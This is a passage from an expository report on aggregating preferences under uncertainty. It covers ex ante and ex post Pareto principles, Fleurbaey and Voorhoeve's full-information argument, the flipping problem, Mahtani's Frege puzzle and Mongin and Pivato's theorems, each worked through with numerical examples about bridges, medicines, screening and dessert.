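### Authority over values and authority over facts

Evidence that anyone can examine bears on a member's probabilities but not on her tastes. If the riverside member thinks the chance of a flood is only 1 in 100, the planner can show her a century of river records, but it has no such records to show her if she dislikes the look of the flood barrier. On this argument, members have final authority over their own values but not over the facts. The planner should therefore take only the values from them, as it does under the ex post criterion, and need not follow preferences that also reflect their beliefs.

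Tastes have less authority than the argument requires. The economist Paul Samuelson observed in a 1947 passage, quoted by Mongin, that societies don't let even sane adults eat and drink whatever they think best, or sell themselves to consume more now. Many tastes also contain opinions about the facts. A traditionalist in L who dreads city life may never have seen a city, and a month in T could change her mind. A supporter of the argument can reply that evidence bears on the factual part of her taste, and that the rest is for her to decide. This reply preserves the distinction between tastes and beliefs in principle but makes it much harder to apply, because the planner has to find out which parts of a taste are factual.

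Probabilities may be less open to correction than the argument requires. Savage's axioms permit two people to hold different probabilities, and a single event refutes neither of them. If the influx comes, the traditionalists can say that they never called it impossible and that unlikely things happen. But people still have to revise their probabilities in response to evidence. Someone who gave a probability of 0.2 to each of a hundred unrelated events, and then saw eighty of them occur, would find those probabilities hard to defend.

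The argument is therefore strong where the evidence is good, as with floods on a well-measured river. It is weaker where the evidence is poor, as with the first bridge between two countries, because the planner is then no better placed than the members to judge the probabilities. Even if the members aren't sovereign over the facts, it doesn't follow that the planner is. The argument supports using the planner's probability only to the extent that the planner has better evidence or uses the same evidence better.

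A related complaint, from the philosopher John Broome, is that the Pareto principle itself confuses two sensible ideas. The democratic principle links people's preferences with what should come about, and the principle of general good links what is good for each person with what is good overall. The Pareto principle combines the first half of the democratic principle with the second half of the principle of general good, so it links people's preferences with what is good overall. In *Weighing Goods*, Broome (1991) calls the result "an ill-begotten hybrid". Applied to L, the democratic principle implies that the bridge should be built because the people want it, and the principle of general good implies that the bridge is an improvement if it is good for both groups. Neither principle allows the planner to infer from the people's preference for the bridge that it is an improvement.

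Mongin draws a similar contrast but still allows a unanimity principle about preferences, provided that the planner also considers people's reasons.

The hybrid has a convincing defence for familiar choices, where preferences are good evidence of people's interests because most people know more about their own lives than a planner does. The defence fails for the bridge, because the modernisers' wish is evidence of their interests only if an influx is fairly likely, and the traditionalists' wish only if it is fairly unlikely.

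The planner could consider the members' expected welfare instead of their preferences, and calculate it with the same probabilities for everyone. It could then still follow a version of the ex ante Pareto principle, preferring any option that raises every member's expected welfare. The objections so far don't apply to this version, because it doesn't depend on conflicting beliefs or defer to anyone's mistakes, and a planner that adds utilities satisfies it automatically. However, the argument from full information is also an objection to this version.

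### Choosing as one would with full information

In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force had to decide whether to recommend routine mammograms, X-ray screening for breast cancer, to all women aged 40 to 49. Screening can find a cancer early enough to lengthen a woman's life or improve its quality, but the first test and the follow-up tests also cause small to moderate physical and psychological harm. The Task Force judged that for each woman the expected harm modestly outweighed the expected benefit, so it recommended against routine screening.

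Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, use this decision about routine screening to illustrate the ex ante Pareto principle. Each woman's prospects are slightly better without routine screening, but more women die early. They give no figures for the costs and benefits of screening, and develop their argument with a simpler case that does have figures.

Adam and Bill are ten years old and about to go blind. A stranger, Teresa, can produce only one of two medicines and must give the same one to both. Full sight has a utility of 1, a considerable impairment 0.8, and a severe impairment 0.65. The two states are equally likely.

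| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal medicine: Adam | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Equal medicine: Bill | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Risky medicine: Adam | 1 | 0.65 | 0.825 |
| Risky medicine: Bill | 0.65 | 1 | 0.825 |

The risky medicine gives each boy a higher expected utility than the equal medicine, but Teresa cares about equality. If she knew whether Adam or Bill would keep his sight under the risky medicine, she would choose the equal medicine for the other boy's sake.

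Teresa might try to justify the risky medicine by telling each boy that she weighed his chances exactly as a guardian with her information would. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that a guardian's job is to represent the child's real interests, and that a guardian who knows more does this better. Suppose Teresa knew that the medicine would restore Adam's sight and leave Bill severely impaired, while Bill's guardian still thought the odds were even and approved. She could hardly cite that approval to Bill, knowing that it came from ignorance. She also couldn't cite it if she could have learned the truth without giving anything up but hadn't bothered.

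In the actual case she can't find out the state. But she can work out that if both guardians knew it, one would object to the risky medicine, and she would side with him whichever one it was. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose the equal medicine now. Their principle is that if someone knows she would rightly rank two options the same way in every state that might occur, she should rank them that way before she knows the state.

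This is another case of statewise dominance, like the earlier choice between m and m′, but it also shows why the members' agreement on the riskier option deserves so little deference. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey makes the same point by imagining an omniscient being who shares the planner's view of how good each outcome is. If this being told the planner what to do, the planner should obviously obey. When one option is better in every state, the planner already knows that the being would recommend it.

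This argument does not depend on disagreement about probabilities, and would hold even if Adam, Bill and Teresa all agreed that the odds were even. Fleurbaey says that people's preferences before the facts are known deserve less respect than their informed preferences, even when everyone holds the same beliefs. His example is a change in the climate that could take one of two courses. In one, people at high latitudes gain and people at low latitudes suffer, and in the other the reverse happens. Either way, the distribution of well-being is much worse than it would have been without the change. Yet nobody's expected utility need fall, since each person has a chance of gaining, and a planner who looked only at expected utilities would call the change harmless.

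The argument leaves out many choices that the other arguments cover. A planner that adds utilities would build the bridge in L if it knew that only a trickle of trade would follow, and refuse if it knew that an influx would. Because full information would lead to different decisions in different states, the principle gives no guidance. It also gives none if Adam is the only patient, or if both boys are certain to share the same fate. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept the expected utility ranking in such cases. Their principle applies when the planner can predict the pattern of gains and losses but not who will gain or lose. Screening comes close to this, because in a large population a health authority can estimate how many women have a cancer that a mammogram would detect, without knowing who they are.

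The conclusion also depends on how much the planner cares about equality. Compared with the equal medicine, the risky one gives one boy 0.2 more utility and the other 0.15 less. Teresa therefore prefers the equal medicine only if she gives each unit of loss more than 4/3 the weight of each unit of gain. A planner that adds utilities prefers the risky medicine in both states, with a total of 1.65 against 1.6. So does one that adds square roots of utilities, by about 1.81 to 1.79. For these planners, the principle of full information supports the risky medicine. Likewise, if the expected costs of screening exceed the expected benefits for each woman, they also do in total, and only a planner that gives extra weight to the women who would die early has a reason to overrule the Task Force.

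Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve extend the principle to cases where one option is better than another in some states and equally good in the rest. In his earlier paper, Fleurbaey thought a strict preference much less compelling in such cases, because the two options may be equally good in the state that occurs.

### The claims of each person's prospects

The opposing view starts from what each person can reasonably hope for before the facts are known. Gibbard (1982), in *The Prospective Pareto Principle and Equity of Access to Health Care*, describes life as a series of gambles and public policy as helping to determine which gambles are open to people. He suggests that if a policy improves at least one person's prospects and worsens nobody's, there is a reason to prefer it and no reason to prefer the alternative. Anyone who believes that morality exists for the benefit of human beings should find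 this acceptable. By this standard, there is no reason to prefer routine screening, since on the available evidence every woman in the age group does slightly better without it.

Gibbard also shows how much this modest-looking principle implies. He thinks there is a good case that it leaves no moral right to equal health care, except in special circumstances or as part of a right to full economic equality. It can also require a health system to withhold a very expensive treatment, even if it is the most effective one for a grave illness. He leaves open whether such conclusions discredit the principle.

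Contractualists, who think an action must be justifiable to each person it affects, disagree about the same issue. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the view that each person's claim depends on a policy's expected value for that person before the outcome is known. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* replies that this view has implications contractualists would find very hard to accept, and that they should judge by outcomes instead.

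Fleurbaey responds to the appeal to prospects by arguing that they usually reflect ignorance. A woman with an undetected tumour already has it, and her prospects are good only because nobody knows. He expects anyone who believes in truly undetermined events to object to the word "ignorance". He replies that most practical risks concern facts people don't know, and that even before an undetermined event they have less information than they will have afterwards. The tumour comparison fits screening well, but it fits less well for policies whose effects depend on accidents that haven't happened yet.

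*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* also argues that the ex ante principle is not completely defined until someone settles what a person's prospects are. Under the risky medicine, Adam and Bill each have an expected utility of 0.825. But Teresa can also think of one of them as "the boy who will end up worse off", and that boy's prospects under the risky medicine are 0.65 for certain. On the "supervaluationist" reading the paper favours, the ex ante principle would require Teresa to choose the risky medicine only if it were better however she picks the boys out. It isn't, so the principle would no longer require that choice.

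A supporter of the risky medicine may instead appeal to fairness, since the medicine gives each boy an equal chance of full sight. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve leave open whether equal chances matter in themselves. If they do, Teresa should count them when she evaluates the outcomes, and ask whether it is worse for both boys to be considerably impaired or for one to be severely impaired after having had a fair chance of a cure. She will know her answer before she knows which state obtains, so she can still decide as she would with full information.

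The role of the decision maker matters too. Teresa is a stranger with no special duty to serve the boys. A doctor acts for each patient, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve agree that doctors should not advise a woman to have a test that is likely to do her more harm than good. But they think members of the Task Force, as public officials, are also responsible for how health is distributed. The officials could move money from services that modestly benefit each woman to training or equipment that reduces false alarms, until a mammogram was no longer a net burden in expectation. Doctors could then honestly recommend it. The funding shift and the screening together might still leave every woman with slightly worse prospects than no screening, but the officials would have reason to choose them because they would prevent many early deaths.

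The hardest case for the full-information argument comes from Fleurbaey himself. Ann and Bob face two equally likely states, and the planner has three options. Fleurbaey's version contains a small quantity that can take many values, and this report uses 0.05.

| Option | Ann's utility in states 1 and 2 | Bob's utility in states 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gambles | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Ann gambles alone | 4.05, 0.05 | 2, 2 |
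| Both share a gamble | 2.95, 0.95 | 2.95, 0.95 |

If Ann gambles alone, she expects 2.05 instead of 2 and Bob is unaffected, so it seems that the planner should prefer this to not gambling. The shared gamble gives each of them an expected 1.95, so not gambling is better than sharing the gamble. Ann's gamble is therefore better than the shared one. But in both states, the shared gamble is more equal than Ann's and gives up little total utility. A planner who adds the square roots of their utilities scores the shared gamble at about 3.44 and Ann's at 3.43 in state 1, and the shared gamble at 1.95 and Ann's at 1.64 in state 2. By the principle of full information, the shared gamble is then better than Ann's, which contradicts the earlier ranking.

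The planner must give up at least one of these principles. The square-root planner avoids the conflict by refusing to let Ann gamble, although she can expect to gain and nobody else is affected. Fleurbaey favours rules that follow people's expected utilities whenever everyone is sure to end up equally well off. If such rules are averse to inequality, the verdict on Ann's gamble can depend on how well off Bob is. In practice only the dead face no risk at all, so a planner might have to ask how well past generations lived before evaluating a risk to the living.

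He acknowledges that Ann's claim is harder to dismiss than the general ex ante principle, because the planner can't say it already knows how the gains and losses will be distributed. He also proves that the conflict is general. Suppose a planner obeys statewise dominance and lets any group take a risk that its members share equally, provided they expect to gain and everyone else's welfare is certain and unchanged. The planner must then rank options by a weighted sum of expected utilities, which rules out any special concern for equality. For such a planner, the full-information argument no longer favours the equal medicine or routine screening.

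## Whether the verdict depends on how outcomes are described

Some of the best arguments for the ex post criterion rely on statewise dominance. A planner can refuse the prospect h, or the duel, without judging how likely each state is, because the members' utilities add up to a loss in every state. This assumes that the utility listed for a state is what the member will get in that state. But most descriptions of states leave something unspecified. In Mongin's bridge story, an "influx" could mean factories or holidaymakers, and the traditionalists' utility of −25 is then an average over the kinds of influx they expect.

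Hild, Jeffrey and Risse (2003), in *Flipping and ex post aggregation*, argue that the ex post criterion is unstable. When the members analyse the same situation in more detail, the planner's preference can reverse even though no member's preference has changed. With still more detail it can reverse again. They call these reversals flipping.

### Dessert for two

They give a worked example in a chapter of Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark's *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008). Alice and Bob are being treated to dinner and must order the same thing. The menu offers an unspecified dessert. On a common scale, dessert has a utility of 8 for Alice and 4 for Bob, and going without has a utility of 0 for both, so both want it. They are sure that dessert will be ice cream or pie, and that any ice cream will be chocolate or vanilla. The planner adds their utilities and averages their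 probabilities.

| If they order dessert | Alice's probability | Bob's probability | Average | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | −16 | 16 | 0 |
| – chocolate | 1/8 | 1/2 | 5/16 | 68 | −136 | −68 |
| – vanilla | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/16 | −100 | 320 | 220 |
| Pie | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 16 | −32 | −16 |

If the planner treats "dessert" as a single outcome, it adds 8 and 4, gets 12, and orders.

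Suppose the planner now distinguishes ice cream from pie. Alice still expects −16 × 1/4 + 16 × 3/4 = 8 from dessert, and Bob still expects 16 × 3/4 − 32 × 1/4 = 4. But the planner's totals are 0 for ice cream and −16 for pie. At even odds it expects −8, so it declines.

Next the planner distinguishes chocolate ice cream from vanilla. Alice thinks the two equally likely if ice cream comes, so her −16 for ice cream is the average of 68 for chocolate and −100 for vanilla. Bob thinks chocolate twice as likely as vanilla, so his value for ice cream is (−136 × 2 + 320)/3 = 16. Neither has changed their mind about anything. The planner's expected total is now −68 × 5/16 + 220 × 3/16 − 16 × 1/2 = 12, so it orders dessert after all. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse add that splitting pie into apple and banana could bring the total back to −8, and that an algorithm can continue these reversals indefinitely.

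The planner gives ice cream a probability of 1/2 both before and after it considers the flavours, but the value of ice cream rises from 0 to 40.

The chapter quotes an early defence of the ex post approach by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. In 1968 he advised anyone consulting a panel of experts to keep the experts' probabilities apart from their utilities, and to break the question down wherever possible to find the basic sources of disagreement. Alice and Bob's planner follows this advice, and its decision depends on how far it breaks the question down.

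### What the result covers

According to the flipping theorem, there are some combinations of beliefs and utilities for which the planner's ranking of two options reverses endlessly as outcomes are described in finer detail. Many groups will never face such a case. The example uses averaging and adding, but the people who devised it hold that the problem can arise for any ex post rule that satisfies the ex post Pareto principle.

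In *Stable Aggregation of Preferences*, Hild similarly concludes that any Pareto optimal rule that pools the members' utilities separately from their beliefs must be unstable. He gets an infinite series of reversals by adding the condition that the group's choice between two options doesn't depend on which other options exist. The same condition makes ex ante rules stable. In the example, an ex ante planner adds 8 and 4 however finely anyone describes dessert.

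The 2008 example uses the decision theory that Richard Jeffrey developed with the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In that theory, people have preferences between events, such as having dessert and having none. An event's value is the average value of the ways it could come about, weighted by their probabilities given the event. Eating ice cream can therefore have a value, and so can the more specific events of eating chocolate ice cream and eating vanilla.

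Savage's theory, which this report has used so far, separates acts, states and consequences, and a consequence is supposed to include everything the person cares about. The arithmetic still works in this framework if the states describe what the kitchen has prepared and ordering doesn't change that. But on a strict reading of Savage, "ice cream" is not a consequence for Alice, because it could give her either 68 or −100. Savage knew that people work with simplified models, which he called small worlds, and Hild presents his results as a study of what happens when a group enlarges its small world.

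The theorem is more awkward for supporters of the ex post criterion than the earlier impossibility results. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1979 that a planner who combines probabilities and utilities separately will sometimes overrule a unanimous preference, unless one member dictates. Anyone who has given up the ex ante Pareto principle can accept that result. But giving up the principle doesn't help with flipping, because the planner then contradicts only its own earlier judgement.

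Mongin and Pivato write in their handbook chapter that if the ex ante criterion prevails despite its faults, it will be because it has no genuine ex post alternative. But Hild, Jeffrey and Risse think the ex ante approach has severe difficulties of its own, because the impossibility theorem implies that it cannot respect unanimous preferences in a group whose members really differ.

### Beliefs inside the utilities

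The verdict switches because Alice's −16 for ice cream is an expected utility that depends on her belief that the flavours are equally likely, and Bob's 16 depends on his different belief. When the planner adds these two numbers, it applies the ex post criterion to whether the ice cream arrives and the ex ante criterion to everything after that. At the first stage, where dessert was a single outcome, it applied only the ex ante criterion.

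One reply is that the planner should describe outcomes finely enough to settle everyone's welfare before adding it up. If nothing beyond the flavour matters to Alice and Bob, the right score is 12, and the −8 came from describing outcomes too coarsely. The 2008 chapter anticipates this reply and concedes that the problem disappears if the planner works with "ultimate states", which specify everything anyone might care about, including births, wars and football scores. But no human being can do that, so the chapter concludes that ex post aggregation is possible in principle but impossible in practice, "a pipe dream".

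The planner doesn't need the ultimate states, however, if it can show that the remaining details would not change its decision. It can ignore any detail that doesn't affect anyone's welfare, such as the colour of the bowl, because splitting an outcome by such a detail leaves its total utility the same. With dessert, both members care a great deal about every detail, but the planner can still measure a detail's effect. Given ice cream, the planner's probability for chocolate is 5/8, and Alice's is 1/2. Her utilities for the flavours differ by 168, so replacing her probability with the planner's raises her utility from ice cream by 168 × 1/8 = 21. Bob's utilities differ by 456 and the probabilities differ by 1/24, which adds the other 19 of the 40.

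A further detail can therefore change the score only if some member cares about it and disagrees with the planner about how likely it is. For the score to fall by 20 again, the missing details must be able to change the members' utilities by at least 20 in total. If the planner can establish that they could change those utilities by less than its margin of 12, it can safely order. A planner can usually establish this at a restaurant, but I would not expect anyone to be able to for the first bridge between two countries, so the theorem remains a serious practical objection there.

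The planner can also stop the switching by using one probability for the details as well as the outcomes. It then calculates what Alice and Bob can each expect from ice cream by its own probabilities, instead of taking Alice's −16 and Bob's 16 as given. This gives 68 × 5/8 − 100 × 3/8 = 5 for Alice and −136 × 5/8 + 320 × 3/8 = 35 for Bob. Ice cream now scores 40 before the planner considers the flavours separately, and dessert scores 12 at every level of detail. Any other single probability would also give dessert a stable score, such as 7 with Alice's probabilities or 17 with Bob's.

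With this solution, the planner can no longer just ask Alice how much she would like ice cream, because her answer depends on which flavour she expects. It has to know how she feels about each flavour and then assign ice cream a value of 5 where she would assign −16. The earlier difficulty of separating tastes from factual beliefs therefore returns for every outcome the planner leaves partly unspecified, and the planner still has to justify the probability it uses.

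A planner that doesn't add utilities can also change its verdict when outcomes are described in more detail, even if everyone agrees on every probability. In the earlier choice between m and m′, a planner that ignored the states would see only an average utility of 45 for each member under m and 44.5 under m′. If it added the square roots of these utilities, it would score m at about 13.42 and m′ at about 13.34, and choose m. Once it distinguishes the states, the scores are 12 and 13, and it chooses m′. If every utility under m′ then turned out to be an even chance of double that amount or nothing, the score of m′ would drop to about 9.2 and the planner would return to m. An egalitarian planner needs outcomes that settle each person's welfare, because it cares how unequal people end up, and averages hide that.

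Flipping also weakens the argument from statewise dominance. When the planner distinguished only ice cream from pie, the totals were 0 and −16, so it could have told Alice and Bob that dessert would not benefit them on balance whichever came. That would have been false, since vanilla brings a total gain of 220. The refusal of h is independent of any view of the odds only if A's loss of 25 and B's gain of 20 are what they will actually get, not what they expect on average. The duel meets this condition better than most cases, because few further details could make up for being killed. The same condition applies to the one of Mongin and Pivato's two 2019 compromises that keeps the ex post criterion in full.

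### The same people under different descriptions

The ex ante Pareto principle has a similar difficulty with people, because their prospects can depend on how we identify them, as Adam's and Bill's did. The philosopher Anna Mahtani raised this difficulty in *The ex ante pareto principle* (2017) and connected it with a puzzle from the logician Gottlob Frege, in which someone is sure that the evening star is a planet but doubts that the morning star is, although both are Venus.

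Suppose a doctor has test results for two patients, Carla and Dev, but the labels have come off. She knows that a drug would harm patient 1 and help patient 2, and thinks Carla and Dev are equally likely to be patient 1. She must give the drug to both or to neither.

| Description | Utility without the drug | Expected utility with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Carla | 10 | 11 |
| Dev | 10 | 11 |
| Patient 1 | 10 | 8 |
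| Patient 2 | 10 | 14 |

The drug improves everybody's prospects when the two people are listed by name, so the ex ante principle requires it. But when the same people are listed by file number, the drug makes one person's prospects worse, so the principle requires nothing, even though the doctor's evidence is the same. Mahtani argues in *Frege’s Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* that nearly every policy choice allows many rival sets of descriptions, even when the population is fixed.

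On the supervaluationist reading she favours, the principle no longer supports the drug if file numbers are acceptable descriptions, and it settles fewer choices as one accepts more descriptions. In *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, Bovens (2024) objects to this use of supervaluation.

A supporter of the ex ante principle has a simpler answer when the members can speak for themselves. Carla and Dev each think of themselves as "me", not as a numbered patient. Both want the drug, and the principle concerns what they want. This answer helps less when the planner has to work out people's prospects for them, as a health authority does for small children, because the planner can do so by name or by file number.

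The ex post criterion avoids the puzzle as long as the planner treats the members alike. In either state, the drug leaves one person at 8 and the other at 14. A planner who adds utilities gives the drug, because the total is 22 with it and 20 without it. A planner who adds the square roots of utilities also gives it, because the totals are about 6.57 and 6.32. A planner who considers only the worse-off person refuses, because that person would be at 8 with the drug and 10 without it. None of these planners needs to know which patient is Carla. The puzzle therefore gives no reason to choose one of them over another, and it doesn't help any of them decide when a description of the outcomes is detailed enough.

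If the planner gives members unequal weights, the verdict again depends on how outcomes are described. If Carla's welfare counts three times as much as Dev's, the drug scores 3 × 11 + 11 = 44, compared with 40 without it. If patient 1's welfare counts three times as much as patient 2's, the drug scores 3 × 8 + 14 = 38, compared with 40 without it. A planner with a reason to favour one member must therefore also say whether the reason applies to Carla or to whoever has the first file.

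## Mongin and Pivato's results on two sources of uncertainty

People who disagree about some facts usually agree about others. Two neighbours can disagree about where house prices are heading and still accept that a fair coin lands heads half the time. Spurious unanimity depends on opposed beliefs, so a planner that drops the ex ante Pareto principle altogether may be giving up more than it has to, since it could still follow the members' shared preferences wherever only agreed odds are at stake. In *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* (*Economic Theory*, 2020), Mongin and Pivato work out how much of either the ex ante or the ex post criterion a planner can add to the other before the impossibility returns.

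### A bridge with two unknowns

In this paper's version of the bridge story, a government considers linking an island to the mainland, and nobody knows which way most of the traffic will go. The islanders hope and expect that most of it will leave the island, the mainlanders hope and expect the reverse, and both groups want the bridge.

A second unknown, which is not in the paper, helps illustrate the results. A severe storm may hit the bridge in its first winter, and everyone accepts from the weather records that the chance is 1 in 4. A state is now a pair (s, o), where s is the direction of the traffic and o is the weather. Islander A gives outward traffic, away from the island, a probability of 0.6, and mainlander B gives it 0.4. Without the bridge, both have a utility of zero.

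| Utility from the bridge | Outward, calm | Outward, storm | Inward, calm | Inward, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (islander) | 24 | 8 | −24 | −28 |
| B (mainlander) | −24 | −28 | 24 | 8 |

If A knew that the traffic would go outward, A would expect 3/4 × 24 + 1/4 × 8 = 20 from the bridge. For inward traffic, A would expect −25. B would expect −25 for outward traffic and 20 for inward traffic. Once the weather is averaged out, the bridge is therefore equivalent to the earlier prospect h, from which A and B each expect 2.

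Mongin and Pivato call s the subjective source of uncertainty and o the objective source, but these are only labels at first. The paper assumes that each member and the planner can rank all prospects, and that small changes in a prospect don't abruptly change its place in the ranking. It doesn't assume probabilities, even for the objective source, so any probabilities must be derived from the rankings.

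### Preferences with one unknown left

A ranking of whole prospects also contains preferences about parts of them. If two prospects yield the same outcomes when the traffic goes inward and differ only when it goes outward, A prefers the higher-ranked one conditional on outward traffic. This works only if the ranking of the two doesn't depend on the outcomes they share, since otherwise A's conditional preferences may form a cycle. When the ranking never depends on shared outcomes in this way, it is separable in s, and the conditional preferences form an ordering. This separability is a limited form of Savage's sure-thing principle, because it covers events such as "outward traffic" and "storm" but not every combination of the four states.

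Interim preferences are conditional preferences when one of the two sources of uncertainty is resolved and the other is not. They are invariant if they stay the same however the resolved source turns out. Suppose that if A learned the traffic will go outward, A would rather have 10 if the winter is calm than 25 if it is stormy. If A's interim preferences are invariant, A would make the same choice on learning that the traffic will go inward. The comparison is hypothetical, so the traffic doesn't have to be settled before the weather.

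With two sources, the Pareto principle takes four forms, which give different verdicts on the bridge.

| Pareto principle | Still unresolved | Verdict on the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | Direction and weather | Both members expect 2, so the planner must prefer it |
| Subjective interim | Direction | In a calm winter both expect 4.8, so the planner must prefer it; in a stormy one both expect −6.4, so the planner must reject it |
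| Objective interim | Weather | One member expects 20 and the other −25, so there is no verdict |
| Ex post | Nothing | One member gains and the other loses in every state, so there is no verdict |

All four are strong principles in the sense explained earlier.

The objective interim principle does settle some other choices. Suppose engineers can reinforce the bridge, which lowers each member's utility by 2 in a calm winter and raises it by 12 in a stormy one. Whatever the traffic, each member expects to gain 1/4 × 12 − 3/4 × 2 = 1.5, so the planner must prefer the reinforced bridge to the ordinary one. A and B still disagree about the traffic, but that disagreement doesn't affect their preference for reinforcement.

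### What each criterion requires

Mongin and Pivato first find assumptions that yield each criterion separately. By their Proposition 1, if every member has interim preferences of both kinds, and these are invariant orderings, then each member maximises subjective expected utility, with one set of probabilities for the direction and another for the weather. If the planner also obeys the ex ante Pareto principle, its ranking rises with the members' expected utilities, which is the ex ante criterion. This criterion does not yet require A and B to agree about storms, or the planner to add their expected utilities. The planner could instead multiply them, if they were all positive, to favour whoever expects less.

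Proposition 2 keeps the same assumptions about the planner's interim preferences but replaces the ex ante Pareto principle with the ex post one. This yields the ex post criterion and the earlier formula for W, with the planner's own separate probabilities for the two sources of uncertainty.

Proposition 3 is the earlier result about a planner that obeys the ex ante Pareto principle and ranks outcomes the same way in every state. Under these conditions, A, B and the planner must all give the same probability to each of the four states, so A and B could not hold probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The planner must also add utilities.

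The planner can avoid this result in two ways. One is to keep the ex ante principle but rank outcomes differently depending on the traffic. The other is to keep a single ranking of outcomes but apply the ex ante principle only to uncertainty about the weather. Theorems 1 and 2 describe what each approach allows the planner to do.

### How rankings produce probabilities

Both theorems depend on the mathematics of separable rankings, which the economists Gérard Debreu and W. M. Gorman developed in the 1960s. With two members, two directions and two kinds of weather, a prospect is a block of eight numbers. If the planner's ranking is separable in each member, each direction and each kind of weather, the rate at which the planner trades one number against another cannot depend on the other six, because these groups of numbers overlap. The planner's value for the prospect is then a sum of eight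 terms, one for each number.

Separability lets the planner's ranking be written as a sum of terms, and invariance then yields probabilities by making some of these terms multiples of others. Suppose the planner ranks possible values of the four numbers the same way for a stormy winter as for a calm one. Two sums of this kind give the same ranking only if one is a fixed multiple of the other, apart from a constant. If every storm term is a third of the matching calm term, the planner behaves as though the chance of a storm were 1 in 4.

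If the planner follows the members' expected utilities, the members must therefore agree about the probabilities of a source across which the planner's preferences are invariant. If A put the chance of a storm at 1 in 4 and B put it at 1 in 2, B's weight relative to A's would be three times as large in a storm as in calm weather. The same shift in weights produced the original impossibility.

### Keeping the ex ante criterion

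Theorem 1 starts from the full ex ante criterion. It adds that the planner, too, has interim preferences that form orderings, and that the planner's preferences are invariant across the weather, though not necessarily across the direction of the traffic. The planner's value for a prospect is then

W = Σ q(o) · p_i(s) · u_i(x)

where the sum runs over all members i, directions s and kinds of weather o, and x is what member i gets in that state. The probabilities q for the weather are common to all the members and the planner. The probabilities p_i for the traffic are each member's own. The planner has none for the traffic, although it has them for the weather. Once the direction is s, it scores an outcome by the sum of p_i(s) · u_i(x).

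The planner therefore scores the bridge at 0.6 times A's utility plus 0.4 times B's for outward traffic, and it reverses the weights for inward traffic. It builds the bridge, as the ex ante principle requires. It also obeys the ex post and objective interim principles, because they follow from the assumptions.

Because of these weights, members who gave the actual outcome a higher probability count for more afterwards. Hammond had rejected such weights outright. Mongin and Pivato describe three conflicting intuitions about them, without resolving the conflict. The first supports the weights, because members who thought the actual outcome likely were better predictors and presumably prepared for it, which may deserve a reward. The second supports reversing them, because poor predictors are presumably worse prepared and may need compensation. The third is that questions of social ethics should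 not depend on whose beliefs happened to be right.

The case for rewards is the weakest of these. An islander who thought outward traffic was likely but did nothing to prepare for it still gets the higher weight, and one outcome is poor evidence of who predicts well.

A referee suggested a better defence to Mongin and Pivato: the members themselves might endorse the weights, since their probabilities express how much each state matters to them. A and B might well do so. A's weight is 0.6 if the traffic goes outward and 0.4 if it goes inward, so by A's own probabilities A's expected weight is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. B's expected weight, by B's own probabilities, is also 0.52. Yet the two weights add up to 1 whichever way the traffic goes. Both members expect more than half only because they disagree about the direction, so their endorsement would be another case of spurious unanimity.

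The weights also reproduce the results of trading. In the earlier market example, A and B had logarithmic utility and the same probabilities as here, and A ended up with 1.2 of the two units available in state 1. If the planner of Theorem 1 had two units to divide between them after learning that the traffic went outward, it would give A 1.2 and B 0.8. A planner with equal weights would give them one unit each. Theorem 1 will appeal more to people who think that bettors should live with the results of their bets than to people who think that A and B should not have been betting their welfare on the traffic.

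Corollary 1 shows that the planner cannot adopt any more of the ex post criterion. If the planner's interim preferences must also be invariant across the direction of the traffic, all the members must hold the same probabilities for the direction. The example does not meet this condition, because the weights 0.6 and 0.4 are not a multiple of 0.4 and 0.6.

### Keeping the ex post criterion

Theorem 2 starts from the other side. The planner satisfies the full ex post criterion, with its own probability p(s) for the direction and a single ranking of outcomes. The members have invariant interim preferences, so they too maximise expected utility. The planner respects their shared preferences only under the objective interim principle, when nothing but the weather is unresolved. Its value for a prospect is then

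W = Σ p(s) · q(o) · r_i · u_i(x)

where the sum again runs over members, directions and kinds of weather. The weights r_i are positive and don't vary with the state. Everyone shares q, each member still has private probabilities for the traffic, and p need not bear any relation to them.

With equal weights, the planners of the two theorems evaluate the bridges as follows.

| | Outward, calm | Outward, storm | Inward, calm | Inward, storm | Overall value |
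|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1, ordinary bridge | 4.8 | −6.4 | 4.8 | −6.4 | 4 |
| Theorem 1, reinforced bridge | 2.8 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 7 |
| Theorem 2, ordinary bridge | 0 | −20 | 0 | −20 | −5 |
| Theorem 2, reinforced bridge | −4 | 4 | −4 | 4 | −2 |

The planner in Theorem 1 averages over the weather and adds the results for the two traffic directions, because its weights already include the members' probabilities for the direction. The planner in Theorem 2 averages over the weather and then over the directions, but its probability for the direction makes no difference here because each bridge has the same total whichever direction the traffic takes. Both planners prefer the reinforced bridge to the ordinary one, as the objective interim principle requires, but they disagree about whether to build at all.

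The objective interim principle lets Harsanyi's argument apply within each direction of traffic. Once the direction is settled, the members and the planner face a gamble on the weather whose odds they agree on, and a planner who respects unanimity over such gambles must add the members' utilities. The planner ranks outcomes the same way whichever direction occurs, so the same sum applies to each.

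This lets the planner use the members' own valuations where only agreed odds remain. The planner can ask A and B what the ordinary bridge would be worth to them if the traffic went outward, add their answers of 20 and −25, and get the same −5 as from considering storms separately. The reversals in the dessert example can arise only from details whose odds the members or the planner dispute.

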